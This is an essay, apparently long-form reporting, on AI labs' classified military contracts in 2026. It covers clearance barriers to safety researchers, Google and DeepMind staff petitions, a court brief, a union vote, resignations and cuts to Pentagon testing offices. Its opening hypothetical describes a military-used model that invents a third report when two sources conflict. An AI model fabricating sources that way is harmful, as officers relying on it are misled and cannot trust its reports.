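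Suppose a cleared researcher finds that when two reports give different locations for the same vehicle, the model invents a third report to resolve the conflict. She can tell the officer using it and colleagues cleared for the same programme, but she can't send the example to the people at headquarters who train the model. She could ask security officials to confirm that a general description, such as "invents a source when records conflict", is unclassified. Her uncleared colleagues could then try to reproduce the fault with made-up records and fix it. This would not work if the fault appeared only with the real material, or if describing it would reveal what the military was using the model for.

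Clearances also influence who gets hired. All three of OpenAI's postings ask applicants to have one already, which favours people from the government and its contractors. Few alignment researchers come from either, and many are not US citizens. In the Anthropic lawsuits, the government argued that the company's employment of foreign nationals was a security risk. Ramasamy replied by pointing to the vetting of Anthropic's staff. In June the Commerce Department's export directive briefly barred Anthropic's foreign employees from two of the company's models. So the government already has some say over who does a lab's sensitive work, although it has not openly used that power against safety staff.

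### Letters, a court brief and a union vote

On 16 May 2024, before the current deals, nearly 200 DeepMind workers, about 5% of the lab's staff, signed a letter asking Google to drop its contracts with military organizations. GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind* gives the date and the percentage. TIME reported that the workers thought such contracts broke Google's own AI rules. Less than nine months later, Google removed the weapons pledge from those rules.

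The Pentagon's ultimatum to Anthropic in February 2026 prompted a second round of organizing. Turner organized a petition to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, which about 250 people at DeepMind and Google's research division signed within a day or two. Turner thought Google's management no longer worried about mass petitions but would worry about losing Dean, a leader of the Gemini project. He also preferred to rely on one person because the company could break up a group by offering some of its members more money to stay.

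Dean did not publicly threaten to leave, but on 9 March he signed a court brief supporting Anthropic. The brief had 37 signatories from Google and OpenAI, according to Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Just Filed a Legal Brief in Support of Anthropic*. They argued that punishing a leading American AI company would damage the country's competitiveness (Zeff 2026, *OpenAI and Google employees back Anthropic over basic human rights safeguards*). The signatories spoke only for themselves, and in Anthropic's other case the D.C. Circuit lists a supporting brief from employees of both companies "in their personal capacities".

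On 27 April more than 600 Google employees asked the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified work. Financial Express' *We call on you, Sundar* (2026) says that more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents signed. The employees argued that harmful uses on a classified network could occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them", according to News India Times' *Google Workers Petition CEO Pichai To Refuse Classified AI Work With Pentagon*, which reprints a *Washington Post* report. Their demand went much further than Anthropic's two limits. Turner signed but thought a ban on all classified contracts was the wrong line to draw, though better than no line.

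News of the signed deal broke the same day. The letter eventually reached about 1,000 signatures, according to a DeepMind researcher cited in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026). Google told staff in a memo that it "proudly" worked with the US military and would continue to do so.

On 5 May DeepMind's UK staff asked the company to recognize two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite. Stan (2026) reports that 98% had voted to join, though this percentage does not measure turnout. The staff wanted Google to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI, according to *Google DeepMind UK staff move to unionise over military AI use* (AFP, 2026). *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) describes the bid as an attempt to form the first union at a frontier AI lab.

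### Did the protests change any terms?

The best evidence that staff influenced a lab's agreement comes from OpenAI. Nolan reports that its agreement led to employee dissent, customer boycotts and at least one senior resignation. Altman apologized, and OpenAI announced the extra surveillance wording of 2 March. Outside critics were making the same complaints, so it is unclear how much the staff contributed. OpenAI had published part of the contract, which gave both groups specific wording to criticize.

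Google's staff had no contract text to discuss. Turner says he learned of the signing at 11:45 p.m. through a group chat and Google never announced the deal internally. The DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many colleagues did not know about the deal or even the letter. The reported terms of Google's deal were weaker than OpenAI's.

The court brief may have affected the negotiations without improving the result. On 18 March the *New York Times*, which Turner quotes, reported that the brief had added to some officials' worries that Google might agree to a deal and then back out, as it had over Project Maven in 2018. Turner counts this hesitation as a partial success. It could also have worked against him, because officials who feared that staff would force Google to withdraw would have had a reason to demand terms that gave Google no veto, though there is no evidence that the Pentagon reasoned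 this way.

Turner had also spent vacation days writing a 25-page alternative for Google. His framework would have forbidden autonomous targeting without human control and mass profiling of people, while allowing uses such as missile defence. The chief scientist would appoint a review body to advise on government contracts. The cloud division, which sells the contracts, would hold two of its seven seats, and the body could delay a deal by no more than 10 days. Management could overrule it, but any such decision would have to be disclosed in a yearly report to all AI staff. On 1 April he sent the document to DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. According to Turner, they had not done so when Google signed.

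This account comes only from Turner, who admits that the Pentagon would have rejected his framework. He argues that Google could then have walked away. The department could still have used OpenAI's or xAI's models.

In 2018 about 4,000 employees signed the petition against Maven, and Google let the contract lapse. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google later shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organizing harder. Layoffs have since weakened employees' position. Management can also now say that competitors have accepted similar terms and that Google could be treated as Anthropic was if it refused.

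Internal objections can still succeed when a project is specific enough. Google, for example, withdrew from the drone-swarm competition after an ethics review. Turner accepts that this review has power but doubts it can help with a general licence for lawful uses, because nobody will bring Google each new use to assess.

### Resignations

René Mayrhofer, a director who worked on Android security, resigned in June. *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* (Collins, 2026) takes its headline from a phrase quoted in the article. When Turner published his essay on 15 July, he knew of only one other person who had left over the deal, Mayrhofer.

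Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind research engineer, resigned in October. She had stopped working the day after the April deal became known, using sick leave and holiday. She objected to Google's work for Israel as well as the Pentagon, and had stopped believing that the technology would do more good than harm, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). In the spring she had complained that management's answer to staff was to trust the leadership, and that "it's all left very broad" (IBTimes UK's *Incredibly Ashamed*). The BBC spoke to several other DeepMind workers who had resigned or were about to, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026).

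Only one of the three named people, Turner, describes his work as AI safety, so their departures do not show that DeepMind's safety teams have emptied out.

Dean, who signed a pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons, left Google on 5 August. Turner had criticized him for staying, but says no public information connects his departure to the Pentagon. Several prominent researchers left at the same time, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive, and *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) describes many other problems at the lab.

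### Staff who support the work

The public defence of military work has come mostly from executives. OpenAI argued that the military needs strong models because its adversaries are adopting AI, and said it had also hoped to calm relations between the Pentagon and the labs. Hassabis told staff that Google has to work with governments so that democratic values prevail, and that it still weighs benefits against harms. Turner replies that a promise to weigh each case doesn't rule out any use in advance. He thinks Google could have served democratic governments while refusing a few uses.

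It is hard to know how many employees agree with their managers. Alphabet, Google's parent company, employs roughly 190,000 people, so even 1,000 signatures represent only about half a percent of staff. Some who did not sign may support the work, but others had not heard of the letter or feared for their jobs. Not all the protesters opposed defence work. Turner's framework would have let Google sell a great deal to the military, and Anthropic's cleared staff helped build models for military use.

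### From the Pentagon to the labs

Caroline Zier, who leads OpenAI's national security strategic initiatives, was previously deputy chief of staff to the secretary of defence and has more than 15 years' experience in defence policy, according to Broadband Breakfast. On 2 November she spoke at a Hudson Institute conference on military AI competition with China and urged American negotiators to consider what information they could expect in return for what they shared. Paul Nakasone, the former head of Cyber Command, sits on OpenAI's board.

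Someone who has worked in the secretary's office could improve a lab's limits, because they know how a department lawyer will read "appropriate levels of human judgment" and which promises a commander could keep. They may also see the department's needs as reasonable from the start and find fewer reasons to refuse its requests. Nothing public shows whether Zier has made any particular limit stricter or looser.

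OpenAI's security manager has a more formal tie to the government. The company pays the manager, but the customer designates the role, and the posting calls for close relationships with government security officers. This is normal for classified contracting, but it means that in OpenAI's postings the clearest power to stop work belongs to someone who enforces the government's rules, while the safety researchers have no stated power.

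### The government's own testers

If the labs cannot see how the military uses their models, the military has to find the faults itself. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to test independently whether weapons work under realistic conditions, because the services buying them had an incentive to judge them favorably. In May 2025, weeks before the first lab contract, Hegseth cut the office to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior executive, about half its previous size.

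The office concentrates on major programmes and would probably not have tested every chatbot prototype, but the cut removed experienced people from the Pentagon just as it began to buy software that is unusually hard to test. Heidy Khlaaf, the safety engineer who had criticized the speed of the 2025 awards, told DefenseScoop that the companies' published results suggested their models would fall short of the usual standards for critical military systems. She also worried about using the models for routine office work, because small mistakes in administrative documents can accumulate and affect operational decisions.

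When the same reporter asked about testing for the Pentagon, Anthropic gave no details. It mentioned its "rigorous safety testing", benchmarks on which Claude did well, and an international certificate for AI management. The certificate does not show whether a model summarizes an intelligence report correctly.

The department also has fewer people to study attacks that go wrong. In March 2025 it moved to close the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which helps the forces learn from strikes that harm civilians, even though Congress had written the centre into law. It is harder to trace what happened to the staff who worked on responsible AI.

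Some testing has continued. According to Ramasamy, the Pentagon and its cloud provider checked every new version of Claude Gov before anyone used it in operations. In March 2026, OpenAI said the Pentagon planned a working group of AI labs, cloud companies and its own policy and operational staff to discuss new capabilities and privacy. That would give officials more expert advice, but much of it would come from the companies selling the models.

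The clearest new investment is in cybersecurity, where Trump's June order told the NSA to assess frontier models. OpenAI was recruiting its cyber evaluation lead, at a salary of up to $342,000, in response to the government's plans for more testing. Those tests measure how well a model can attack computers, and the department has announced no comparable programme to measure how often a model reports a sighting that never happened or misreads the law of war.
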